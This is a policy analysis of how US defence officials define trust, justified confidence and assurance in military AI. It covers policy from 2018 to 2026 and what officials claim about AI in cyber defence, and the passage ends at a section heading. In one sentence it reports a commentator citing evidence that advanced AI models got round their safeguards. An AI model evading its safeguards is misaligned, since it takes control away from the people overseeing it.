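# How defence officials describe trust in military AI, and what it means for cyber defence

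## What do defence officials mean by trust in an AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, pick out objects in images and monitor computer networks. In most of these jobs a person acts on what the software produces, and a mistake can kill people or let an intruder into a network. Defence officials therefore talk about military AI largely in terms of trust. Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, told a Pentagon symposium in 2021 that integrating AI "is about trust", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*.

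Defence officials often speak of trust in AI, but the word has no settled meaning. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test military systems, counts 132 uses of "trust" in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress set up in 2018. Academic writing on technology contains more than a hundred definitions of the word. An official who speaks of trusting an AI system may mean that the software works, that soldiers are willing to use it, or that the company selling it is reliable, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others.

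### Trust and the grounds for it

Trust in a military system is a person's or organisation's willingness to rely on it when its failure would hurt them. Trustworthiness is the set of properties in the system that would make such reliance reasonable. Those properties depend on the job. A program that reads satellite images well in the desert may read them badly in a forest. For this reason, one of the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and restated in a memorandum (Department of Defense, 2021), ties testing to "explicit, well-defined uses".

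How much people trust an AI system can differ from how trustworthy it is. In a hypothetical case, a military network produces 10,000 security alerts in a day, and 20 of them come from real intrusions. Nobody can read them all, so the unit running the network has to choose between two AI filters that pass suspicious alerts to human analysts and discard the rest.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
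| Alerts passed to analysts | 100 | 30 |
| Real intrusions among them | 18 | 12 |
| Real intrusions discarded | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 18% | 40% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 99.16% | 99.74% |

The last three rows use standard measures, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists. Precision is the share of alerts passed on by the filter that are real. Recall is the share of real intrusions that the filter passes on. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 alerts that the filter sorts correctly.

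If a missed intrusion does far more harm than a few wasted minutes, A is the better filter. Analysts may well think B is better, because two in every five alerts they open with it are real intrusions and they never see the eight intrusions it discards. Those who use A open four or five false alarms for every real intrusion. If they come to distrust A and close half its alerts unread, they will catch nine intrusions on average, fewer than the twelve they would have caught with B. Accuracy figures don't help in choosing between the filters, because a filter that discarded every alert would score 99.8%.

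Testers call this kind of misjudgement automation bias. In the Department of Defense guidebook, the term covers both consistently overestimating and consistently underestimating an automated system's dependability.

As a remedy, researchers propose calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how well the system performs. An analyst with calibrated trust reads all of filter A's alerts, and uses filter B but also searches what it discards. More trust is therefore not always better, a point officials tend to blur when they give speeches about "building" trust. Sellers have an interest in maximising trust, as *Developing AI Trust* notes, while testers ought to measure both how far people trust a system and how far they should.

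The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, an older piece of automation, is a lethal example of excess trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. *Developing AI Trust* says the operators had the time and the means to check the radar tracks and stop both engagements, but did not because their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question it. Patriot's record encouraged this trust, as it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war. But the Army had tested it against aircraft before the war with only a few intercept flights, tens of live passes and some hundreds of simulated trajectories, and friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties. Success against missiles was poor evidence of how the system would treat a friendly jet. Many other things also had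 to go wrong for the aircrew to die, so the case does not show that excess trust kills by itself.

Officials use the phrase "justified confidence" for reliance based on proper evidence about when a system works and when it fails. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* made it the condition for developing and fielding AI. The commission took the phrase from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and requires stronger grounds the more someone depends on a system. The Pentagon uses "assurance" to mean both the evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use and the work of producing them. A slide in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), from the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, gives the formula "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence".

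For the alert filter, the evidence might be its results on last year's alerts, with the known intrusions marked. The argument is the reason to expect next year's intrusions to look like last year's. The argument matters a great deal for AI because testers cannot try every input. The guidebook lists further obstacles: outputs that are hard to predict, outputs that can change with tiny changes in the input, and inner workings that are hard to read. In cyber defence, opponents also change their methods on purpose.

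Research reviewed in *Developing AI Trust* gives little support for the idea that the filter could achieve the same thing by showing on screen why it flagged each alert. Users often don't examine explanations critically, and merely seeing one can be enough to raise their trust, whether or not it is any good.

"Justified confidence" is a better phrase than "trust" because it prompts people to ask what the justification is. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence left the people in charge to decide, in each circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough, so two officials can endorse the phrase and still disagree about whether to switch the filter on.

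### Who trusts whom

In her 2021 speech, Hicks divided trust by audience. She said operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems, commanders must come to trust the technology's legal, ethical and moral foundations, and the American people must come to trust the values built into it. This division is useful, but officials also use "trust" for relationships it leaves out. Four relationships need to be distinguished.

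The filter example involved an operator's trust in a system, which is the relation researchers can most readily measure. The 2021 memorandum listed "warfighter trust" among its tenets and called for AI that is both "trusted and trustworthy", treating the two as distinct. In 2023 the Pentagon started a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. As part of the center's work, Short, Cady and colleagues, in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe collecting measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top, simulated and force-on-force exercises with AI-enabled weapons. The Pentagon's AI office has also asked industry for tests to determine whether users' trust fits the evidence or is so high that it displaces human judgement, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools for evaluating warfighter*.

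Commanders also have to trust their units, and this meaning of trust is far older than AI. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for running and defending the Pentagon's shared networks, used it at a March 2026 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026). He said that a trained force has the confidence to act on its own initiative, and that demonstrated confidence "leads to trust to make decisions at speed". He was talking about people, but when those people work through AI, their commander relies on the AI too. A commander who trusts a good analyst is also exposed to the errors of the AI filter that the analyst uses, perhaps without ever having seen it.

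Trust between the military and a supplier concerns the company's conduct and its control over the product. The same hearing dealt with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Pentagon had recently designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which bars it from defence work. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had signed an order to remove the company's products within 180 days. On 24 March she told the senators that the system was still in use. Senator Jack Reed thought it odd to keep using something the department had found to be a risk, and Davies answered that the forces needed reasonable time to replace it. Reed had a point, but the two positions are compatible, because a unit can find a model's outputs dependable while the department distrusts the company behind it. The arrangement is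 still uncomfortable, since a supplier may be able to change or withdraw what the unit relies on.

The public, Congress and allied governments mostly cannot inspect the military's systems, so they have to judge the institution. Senator Jacky Rosen told the two witnesses that there was "definitely a trust deficit" between the committee and the department. She was complaining about late and incomplete information, a problem that no test score could have resolved. Allies must also decide whether to share data and whether to fight alongside forces whose software they did not choose.

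Each of these audiences needs different evidence. An operator needs to know what a system is for and when it is likely to fail, more than how its mathematics works. A tester needs access to the system's inner workings. The public may care most about whether the system is fair. The filter's 90% recall would interest an analyst, but Senator Rosen could not use it to judge whether the department answers her letters.

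### How a network is defended

Stanton told the senators that his organisations had made progress in "sensing, logging, aggregating, and analyzing" their data. The operators of most large networks follow some form of this sequence. Suppose an intruder has stolen an officer's password.

1. Sensors record events. Programs on computers and at junctions of the network log each sign-in, file transfer and outside connection, including the intruder's. AI has a modest part here, such as putting records from different systems into a common form or choosing which ones to keep.
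2. Software raises alerts. Older tools compare events with rules that people wrote, such as a list of known hostile addresses. Machine learning adds two methods. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags departures from it, say a sign-in at an hour when the officer never works. A classifier learns from past examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless.
3. Analysts sort the alerts. They discard false alarms, gather related records and work out what happened. The alert filter works at this step. A language model, which is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, can also summarise the logs or draft an account of the incident.
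4. Someone responds. An administrator blocks an address, isolates a machine, resets the password or repairs the flaw. AI can recommend the action. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, could go further and isolate a machine on an Army network, say, before anyone had looked.

The consequences of a mistake depend on the step where it happens. A false alarm at the second step wastes an analyst's time, but at the fourth it can cut a commander off from a working system in the middle of an operation. A missed threat affects every later step, because analysts can't investigate what they aren't shown. Stanton's stated plan is to automate defences and keep human skill for advanced analysis. That is a sensible use of scarce people, but it means they judge only what the software passes on to them.

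Several US bodies share this work. Their parent department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, though many documents still use its older name, the Department of Defense.

- US Cyber Command conducts offensive and defensive cyber operations. Federal law gives its commander broad authority over the military's cyber mission forces, as a Department of War paper on reforming them explains. The command now has its first AI officer, and 2026 is its first year with money set aside for AI, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).
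- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and, through its Cybersecurity Directorate, helps to protect national security systems.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office supplies AI to the forces. Its head, Stanley (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, described its work as equipping the most demanding users, from special operations forces to the combatant commands that direct US forces in the field.
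- The chief information officer, Davies, sets policy for information technology and cybersecurity. She also oversees reform of the authorization to operate, an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a network.
- The Defense Information Systems Agency builds and runs the department's shared networks, and the Department of War Cyber Defense Command defends them. Stanton leads both.
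- The assistant secretary of war for cyber policy, Katherine Sutton, oversees cyber policies and operations and is the secretary's principal adviser on them, according to the speaker's biography in AFCEA NOVA's *Katherine Sutton*.

### Zero trust

The officials who call for trusted AI are also promoting a security doctrine called zero trust, under which a network continuously checks every user, device and program. Older networks put most of their defences at the outer edge and gave wide freedom to anyone already inside, so one stolen password could give an intruder access to much of the network. On a zero-trust network, an intruder with an officer's password faces a new check at each request for data, such as whether the request comes from the officer's usual device and whether the officer's job requires the file.

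Stanton told the Senate Armed Services Committee that perimeter defences deal with known methods of attack, while zero trust is used to "detect, bound, and defeat" new ones. "Bound" is the important verb because zero trust is meant to limit how far intruders can go, on the assumption that some will get in. Thunderdome, his agency's version of zero trust, is spreading as more defence bodies move on to a shared network. He called it proven but gave no figures in the open session.

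Trust in AI and "zero trust" in network security conflict less than they seem to. Zero trust removes standing permission, meaning access granted because a user or program is already inside the network. Officials, at least when they speak carefully, want to rely on an AI system only while evidence supports doing so. On a zero-trust network, an AI system is another program with its own identity and a short list of resources it may access.

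Checks of identity and permission still cannot establish whether a decision is right. An AI agent with valid credentials and permission to isolate machines would pass all of them while isolating the wrong machine. Checks on behaviour might catch the mistake, but they need a settled idea of how the program normally behaves, and AI systems can surprise even their makers. *Developing AI Trust* says this unpredictability hinders both zero-trust policies and formal proofs of safety, and that anyone who uses AI has to accept some vulnerability. Zero trust can limit the damage, for instance by letting an agent isolate office laptops while denying it access to a missile-warning server. Assurance is still needed to judge whether the agent should make decisions about the laptops.

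## How has the US official account of trust changed since 2018?

From 2019 to 2023 the Pentagon's policies treated ethical rules, testing and training as the way to get people to rely on AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department that delay was the greater danger and that obstacles to fielding AI had to be removed. That June President Donald Trump ordered "rigorous" testing but also told the armed forces to adopt AI faster, so official policy now contains both ideas.

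### The policies of 2019 to 2023

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, approved the Pentagon's first AI strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence*. The public saw only a summary, released in February 2019.

That Department of Defense summary directs the department to "accelerate the adoption of AI" and warns that failure to do so would leave the country with irrelevant systems and weaker alliances. Under the heading of military ethics and AI safety, it promises guiding principles, research on robust and secure systems, and new methods of testing. It also acknowledges that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into complex work, and proposes involving users early to address this. These promises concern research and set no standard that a system must meet before anyone uses it.

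In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles for AI. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended a set of principles after 15 months of consultation, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. For the alert filter described earlier, which picks out suspicious alerts for analysts to read, the principles would work roughly like this:

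- Responsible: people use appropriate judgement and care, and they remain answerable for developing, deploying and using AI. If the filter discards a real intrusion, the unit cannot simply blame the software.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A filter that learned mostly from traffic at bases in the United States might keep flagging ordinary sign-ins by troops abroad, and its makers should look for that.
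- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and they can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Someone should be able to find out which past intrusions the filter learned from.
- Reliable: the system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A good score on an office network would not cover a warship.
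- Governable: designers build the system so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

Trust is not one of the five principles, although a Department of the Air Force web page describes later Pentagon guidance as following "ethical principles like trust, accountability, and reliability". The principles describe duties of people and properties of systems, which are grounds for trust rather than trust itself. They also leave a good deal to discretion, because someone still has to decide how much judgement or understanding is "appropriate".

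A year later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence added a practical argument in its chapter on justified confidence. It argued that if AI systems fail unpredictably, commanders will not field them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. A department that wants AI soon therefore needs evidence that the systems work. The commission recommended more effort on robustness, teamwork between people and machines, and testing, along with clearer leadership and accountability. The commission was advisory, so its recommendations did not bind the Pentagon.

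Hicks made much the same argument in her May 2021 memorandum. In June 2022 the Pentagon turned that memorandum into a plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which assigned tasks to particular offices under six tenets. The tenet on "warfighter trust" aimed to make operators familiar enough with the technology to have justified confidence in it. The Pentagon planned to do this through training and a testing framework that would include live monitoring, measures of the uncertainty in an algorithm's output, and user feedback.

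Particular offices were now responsible for building trust. They could be tempted to raise operators' trust by persuading them rather than by improving the system. The tenet guarded against this by tying trust to test results. Whether that worked would depend on how good the tests were and whether anyone acted on the results.

The first of two further documents in 2023 was the Pentagon's January revision of Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter had issued the original in 2012 as deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added ethical principles that new weapons programmes must follow, a flowchart of decisions for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. The revision made the principles part of a formal review,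 but it did little for networks because it kept the directive's exemption for cyber weapons, which CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out in the earlier text.

In November 2023 the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* replaced the 2018 strategy. It pictured the department's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the bottom and responsible AI at the top. It also called for fast delivery in small steps, with users' experience shaping each new version.

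Speed was an aim of Pentagon strategy from the start, and Defense One (2026) counts Hegseth's as the third acceleration strategy in four years. Earlier officials assumed that evidence and speed would support each other, because people adopt what they have reason to trust. They never established how much evidence each use required, or who should give way when a test took longer than a commander wanted to wait.

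### Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth settled that last question in favour of the commander. The department issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026, and he followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The AI strategy memorandum, addressed to senior leaders and combatant commanders, orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). It consists of six pages, which do not contain the word "trust", and a classified annex.

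Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". In his view, the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

In AI research, "alignment" means the extent to which a system pursues the goals people intend for it. On that reading, Hegseth was telling the forces to accept AI that does not always do what they want. But government offices also speak of "aligning" their policies with one another, and the memorandum uses the word in this sense in two other places. It does not define the word, so Hegseth may have meant only that offices should not wait until they all agree. On either reading, the sentence applies the same weighting to every use of AI, from drafting letters to choosing targets.

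The memorandum contains several specific orders.

| Order | Who carries it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Show seven lead projects working with their first users | Project leaders | Six months |
| Arrange to field the latest models within 30 days of public release | Chief Digital and AI Office | None |
| Waive non-statutory requirements and push other obstacles up for a decision | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board", set up by the under secretary for research and engineering | None |
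| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Chief Digital and AI Office | 90 days (9 April 2026) |
| Put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 180 days (8 July 2026) |
| Bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum | Chief Digital and AI Office | None |

None of the seven projects is specifically about defending networks, although one is to develop AI agents for battle management and another is to produce a method for deploying agents in office work. The general orders do apply to cyber defence, because they cover every AI system the department buys, including those that monitor its networks.

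The passage on testing is more ambiguous than summaries of it suggest. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read literally, "blockers to" testing are things that get in the way of testing, such as a long queue for a test range, but "other policies" suggests that testing is itself one of the policies in the way. Hegseth's speech had the same ambiguity. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

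The two readings have opposite effects on justified confidence, because a shorter queue for the test range produces the same evidence sooner, while a waived test produces none. The Barrier Removal Board could shorten the queue or waive the test. It can't waive requirements that Congress has written into law, but the five principles, the 2022 pathway and the reviews under Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, and the memorandum doesn't exempt any of them from waiver. The 30-day target adds pressure to use the waiver because it leaves little time to test a new model on military data.

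### What became of "responsible AI"

The memorandum mentions responsible AI only under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One noted that the document omits ethical use and casts suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. In the 2022 pathway, responsible AI meant governance, training, testing and sound buying, whereas in the memorandum it mainly means that suppliers' models must be free of ideological "tuning" and limits on lawful military use.

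Hegseth wanted models to give "objectively truthful responses", and he made objectivity a primary criterion in buying them. This is sensible to measure for jobs such as filtering alerts, where each alert either came from an intrusion or did not, and a tester can count how often the filter is right. Testers have no comparable set of correct answers for an adversary's intentions. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* accepted that military AI needs factual accuracy but asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses those intentions or recommends targets.

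The new criterion also fits awkwardly with the 2020 principle on equity. Suppose the makers of the alert filter adjust it to stop over-flagging troops abroad. This would reduce unintended bias, in line with the principle, and make the filter more accurate. Hegseth's order presumably allows this, as the adjustment isn't ideological. But the memorandum gives no way to distinguish ideological tuning from other tuning, and every commercial language model has been tuned extensively. A cautious supplier could reasonably be unsure which adjustments to disclose.

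The "any lawful use" terms bar suppliers from restricting uses that the law allows, a demand central to the department's dispute with Anthropic. They make the official account of trust depend more on the department's own judgement. If a supplier's restrictions no longer apply, Congress, allies and the public can rely only on the law and the department's own rules, and the same memorandum lets a board waive those rules.

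Hegseth also changed what officials measure. The AI office is to track how quickly projects field their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Usage is a poor guide to whether a system deserves trust, since analysts might happily use filter B. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* goes further and objects that success now depends on the rate of adoption, not on reliability or performance. That overstates the problem, because a measure of mission impact ought to detect some failures.

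### The June 2026 directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a broader directive covering the military and the intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, it requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, and four properties that every AI system must have:

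- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability of people to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

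These overlap with the 2020 principles. Controllability resembles "governable", and the accountability pillar, which holds commanders and agency heads answerable, resembles "responsible". Trump asked for more robustness than Esper had. Esper's reliability principle required testing only within a system's defined uses, whereas the new definition of robustness extends to conditions outside the intended ones. That suits cyber defence, where attackers look for those conditions. There is no clear equivalent of "traceable", which called for auditable methods and data, and a ban on embedding "ideological bias" replaces "equitable".

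The directive uses the word "trust" about the military itself, which it calls one of "the most trusted institutions in American life" because of its chain of command. When it discusses confidence, it is mostly concerned with supply. It says the forces should have "full confidence" that their tools will be available when needed, and companies should need government approval to disable or materially alter an AI system the forces depend on. Hicks's concern in 2021 was instead whether an operator has good reason to believe what the system puts on the screen.

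Commentators disagree about whether the directive makes US policy more or less cautious, mostly because they compare it with different starting points. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with NSM-25, the Biden administration's national security memorandum that it replaced, and describes a shift from governance first to speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with what Trump's own officials had issued since January 2025 and sees a more cautious turn. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got round their safeguards, and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that attackers could have used it to break into sensitive systems.

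In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials each found more balance in the directive than its critics did. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argued that it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, though he added that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, saw more continuity than change, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. The civil liberties group EPIC was harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the directive pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

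### Which older documents still apply

Hegseth did not repeal any of the earlier documents by name. He ordered the department to comply with one of them, a May 2021 memorandum on data sharing that Hicks had signed. He did not mention her memorandum on responsible AI from the same month.

The 2023 strategy replaced the 2018 strategy, and Trump's directive rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The commission's report never had legal force, but the Pentagon's testing guides still use its vocabulary.

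The status of the five principles, the 2022 pathway and the 2023 strategy is less clear. The Pentagon's announcement of the principles now sits in a historical collection on its website, under a notice that some of the material may be outdated, but that notice does not repeal the policy. The two 2026 memoranda do not repeal any of the three, but both now take precedence over them. This is the main effect of Hegseth's order to align existing guidance, which did not itself rewrite the older texts. If the pathway calls for a testing framework and the memorandum calls for a new model within 30 days, a programme manager knows that the secretary prefers the memorandum's instruction.

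Trump's directive, which outranks Hegseth's memorandum, then complicated the ranking. It orders the secretary to update all relevant policies to fit the four pillars and to review them every year. Hegseth's memorandum must therefore be compatible with rigorous testing. On paper it can be, because the adoption pillar also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers", and someone has to decide which barriers are unnecessary. New guidance has begun to appear. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, signed procedures for AI-assisted software development on 31 August under the title "Accelerated Mission Software" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

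Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Before the deadline, a Pentagon official defended the existing text in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That assurance overstates the rule. CSIS explained, while the 2023 revision was still in preparation, that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that the phrase did not appear in department policy. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not clearly define.

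Congress may remove some of these rules from the department's control. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the bill passed, the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive the reviews. The draft would also require records of how a system selected its targets, which would restore some of what "traceable" meant. It would require a central store of data on failures and near misses as well. The previous year's bills had moved in a similar direction. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes provisions in both the House and Senate committee versions for AI governance frameworks and for teams to assess and oversee models.

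### The case for speed and the case for caution

Safety reviews can easily overlook the harm done by delay, because nobody investigates the attack that a shelved system would have stopped. Suppose a network has 10,000 alerts and 20 intrusions a day, and its analysts can read only 100 of the alerts, with no way to rank them. Reading at random, they would find an average of one intrusion every five days. Filter A, from the earlier example, would show them 18 a day, or nine if it performed only half as well on this network as its makers promised. Even at nine a day, the analysts would miss more than 3,000 intrusions they could have detected if the unit spent a year testing the filter before installing it.

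Competition strengthens the argument for moving quickly. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports a debate in which the side favouring acceleration called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and preferred an imperfect strategy today to a perfect one tomorrow. Their opponents agreed that faster development was crucial but doubted that rapid acceleration made the country safer, since it might lead to escalation. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, who warned that China may be closer to a model like Mythos than many US policymakers hope. If attackers get such a model first, network defenders who are still certifying last year's tools will be at a disadvantage. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

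Hegseth applied his claim about the balance of risks to both the filter and an AI agent that isolates machines. It is probably right for the filter but probably wrong for the agent, because the same number of errors would do more harm if the agent made them. The filter only chooses what people read, so even a very poor one would leave the unit about where it started. With filter A's precision of 18%, an agent that acted on 100 alerts a day would cut off 18 compromised machines and 82 healthy ones. That would be a nuisance on an office network, but at a headquarters during a battle it could disrupt operations as an enemy attack would.

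Hegseth's answer to the charge that speed removes evidence was that evidence would come from use. He wrote that the department would measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and feedback "within days not years". This is a serious idea, because field use can expose faults that no laboratory would find. The strategies of 2018 and 2023 contain versions of it.

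Quick feedback works well only for mistakes that users can see. An analyst notices a false alarm within minutes. If the filter discards a real intrusion, nobody notices until the intruder does some damage or another unit finds the traces, which may take months. By then, if the department is keeping to its 30-day target, it will have replaced the model several times, and the discovery will be evidence about a model no longer in use. From quick feedback, the unit would learn to reduce false alarms but learn little about missed attacks. An organisation that tuned its filters on such feedback could easily end up with filter B.

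Critics also fear that haste will harm decisions about the use of force. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS he worried that the department would move "so fast" that it set policy without thinking through the consequences. According to the same article, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site, and the strike drew scrutiny to the use of AI in targeting. The strike is weak evidence against AI itself, since outdated data can mislead a human planner just as badly. It more strongly supports checking data before a system multiplies the number of targets that people must review. The article says Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours.

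Neither side has measured much. The memorandum gives no example of a useful system that testing delayed and no estimate of the harm any delay caused. Inkstick's criticism is mostly about incentives, which are real but do not show how often fast-tracked systems have failed. More testing would help settle the matter, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Records of what the Barrier Removal Board waived and how the affected systems then performed would also help, but Hegseth's memorandum does not require the board to keep any.

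## What do officials say AI does for detecting and deterring cyber attacks, and does the evidence agree?

The argument for fielding AI quickly rests partly on a belief that it makes networks safer. Defence officials say AI can find and stop intruders faster than people can, and that networks that are hard to break into will discourage enemies from trying. Published tests show that AI is good at finding and repairing software flaws. There is far less public evidence on how well it spots intruders on military networks, and almost none that it has deterred anyone.

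### What witnesses told Congress

At first, most of the testimony came from companies. The Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held hearings on military uses of AI in May 2022, April 2023 and March 2025, each with three witnesses. Six of the nine witnesses worked for firms that sell AI, software or security products: Microsoft and Google in 2022, Palantir and Shift5 in 2023, and Cohere and Scale AI in 2025. The other three came from two research institutes, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and none of the nine spoke for the Pentagon.

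Company witnesses know the technology well, but they also want the government to buy it. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, told senators in 2022 that AI could help defenders prevent, detect and investigate intrusions. Microsoft sells help with all three. He also acknowledged that there was still little information about attackers actually using AI.

By April 2026 officials were treating attackers' use of AI as an established fact. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of war for cyber policy, told the House Armed Services Committee that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber operations (*Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, 2026). She cited industry reports from the previous six months on hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including a February report from Google that attackers were using its Gemini AI model at every stage of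 their operations.

Sutton concluded that the department must quickly adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available. In her view, the first to adopt AI will have an advantage even over "fast followers". She wanted cyber forces to use the models to deny adversaries room to manoeuvre and to defeat attacks that would hamper US operations. She also wanted AI to take over lower-risk work so that specialists could concentrate on harder jobs. But she said the department should integrate frontier AI "urgently, yet with the appropriate safeguards".

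Her evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger than her evidence that it helps defenders. Reports that attackers use Gemini show that they find it useful, but not how many more break-ins it helps them achieve. Her North Korean example is stronger because it includes an outcome. North Koreans have used AI to create false identities convincing enough to get hired by Western firms, which gave them insider access. Her written statement offers no comparable result to support the claim that AI improves defence. The North Korean case also suggests a limit to what AI can detect, since an employee hired under a false name signs in with a genuine account, from the expected laptop, during working hours.

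Sutton's second priority for the department was to "deny our adversaries freedom of movement in cyberspace". On defence, she wanted the military's essential networks to become "hostile terrain", where intruders who get in would struggle to go further, which is also the purpose of zero trust. But she said defence alone was insufficient and asked for a wider range of offensive options. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the phrase echoes the strategy the White House had published in March. Judging whether the policy is working would require separating two effects, because an adversary might lose freedom of movement through better detection or through US attacks on its computers.

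Officials are also enthusiastic about AI because they are short of people. At a hearing a week later, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, said that cyber operators were working overtime and that the military was not ready to produce replacements (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Senator Reed spoke of "chronic readiness problems". In November Mark Gorak, who oversees the Pentagon's cyber workforce, put the shortfall at 24,000 people out of about 240,000 (Vincent, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, 2026). Gorak said AI would become a required part of training for every cybersecurity role. He also plans to test job candidates on a practice network, with a time limit he expects them to miss unless they use AI.

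Lieutenant General Stanton, who defends the Pentagon's networks, argued for automation more urgently in November than he had before the Senate in March. He called AI an "accelerant poured onto everything for which we are responsible", according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026). He said the military must conduct cyber defence "agentically" or fail to keep pace with attackers who use AI.

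That may well be true. If an intruder's software moves through a network in minutes, a defence that waits for an analyst to finish another case will be too late. But a fast defence must also be accurate enough to use, and this argument is not evidence that it would be.

### The missing cyber strategy

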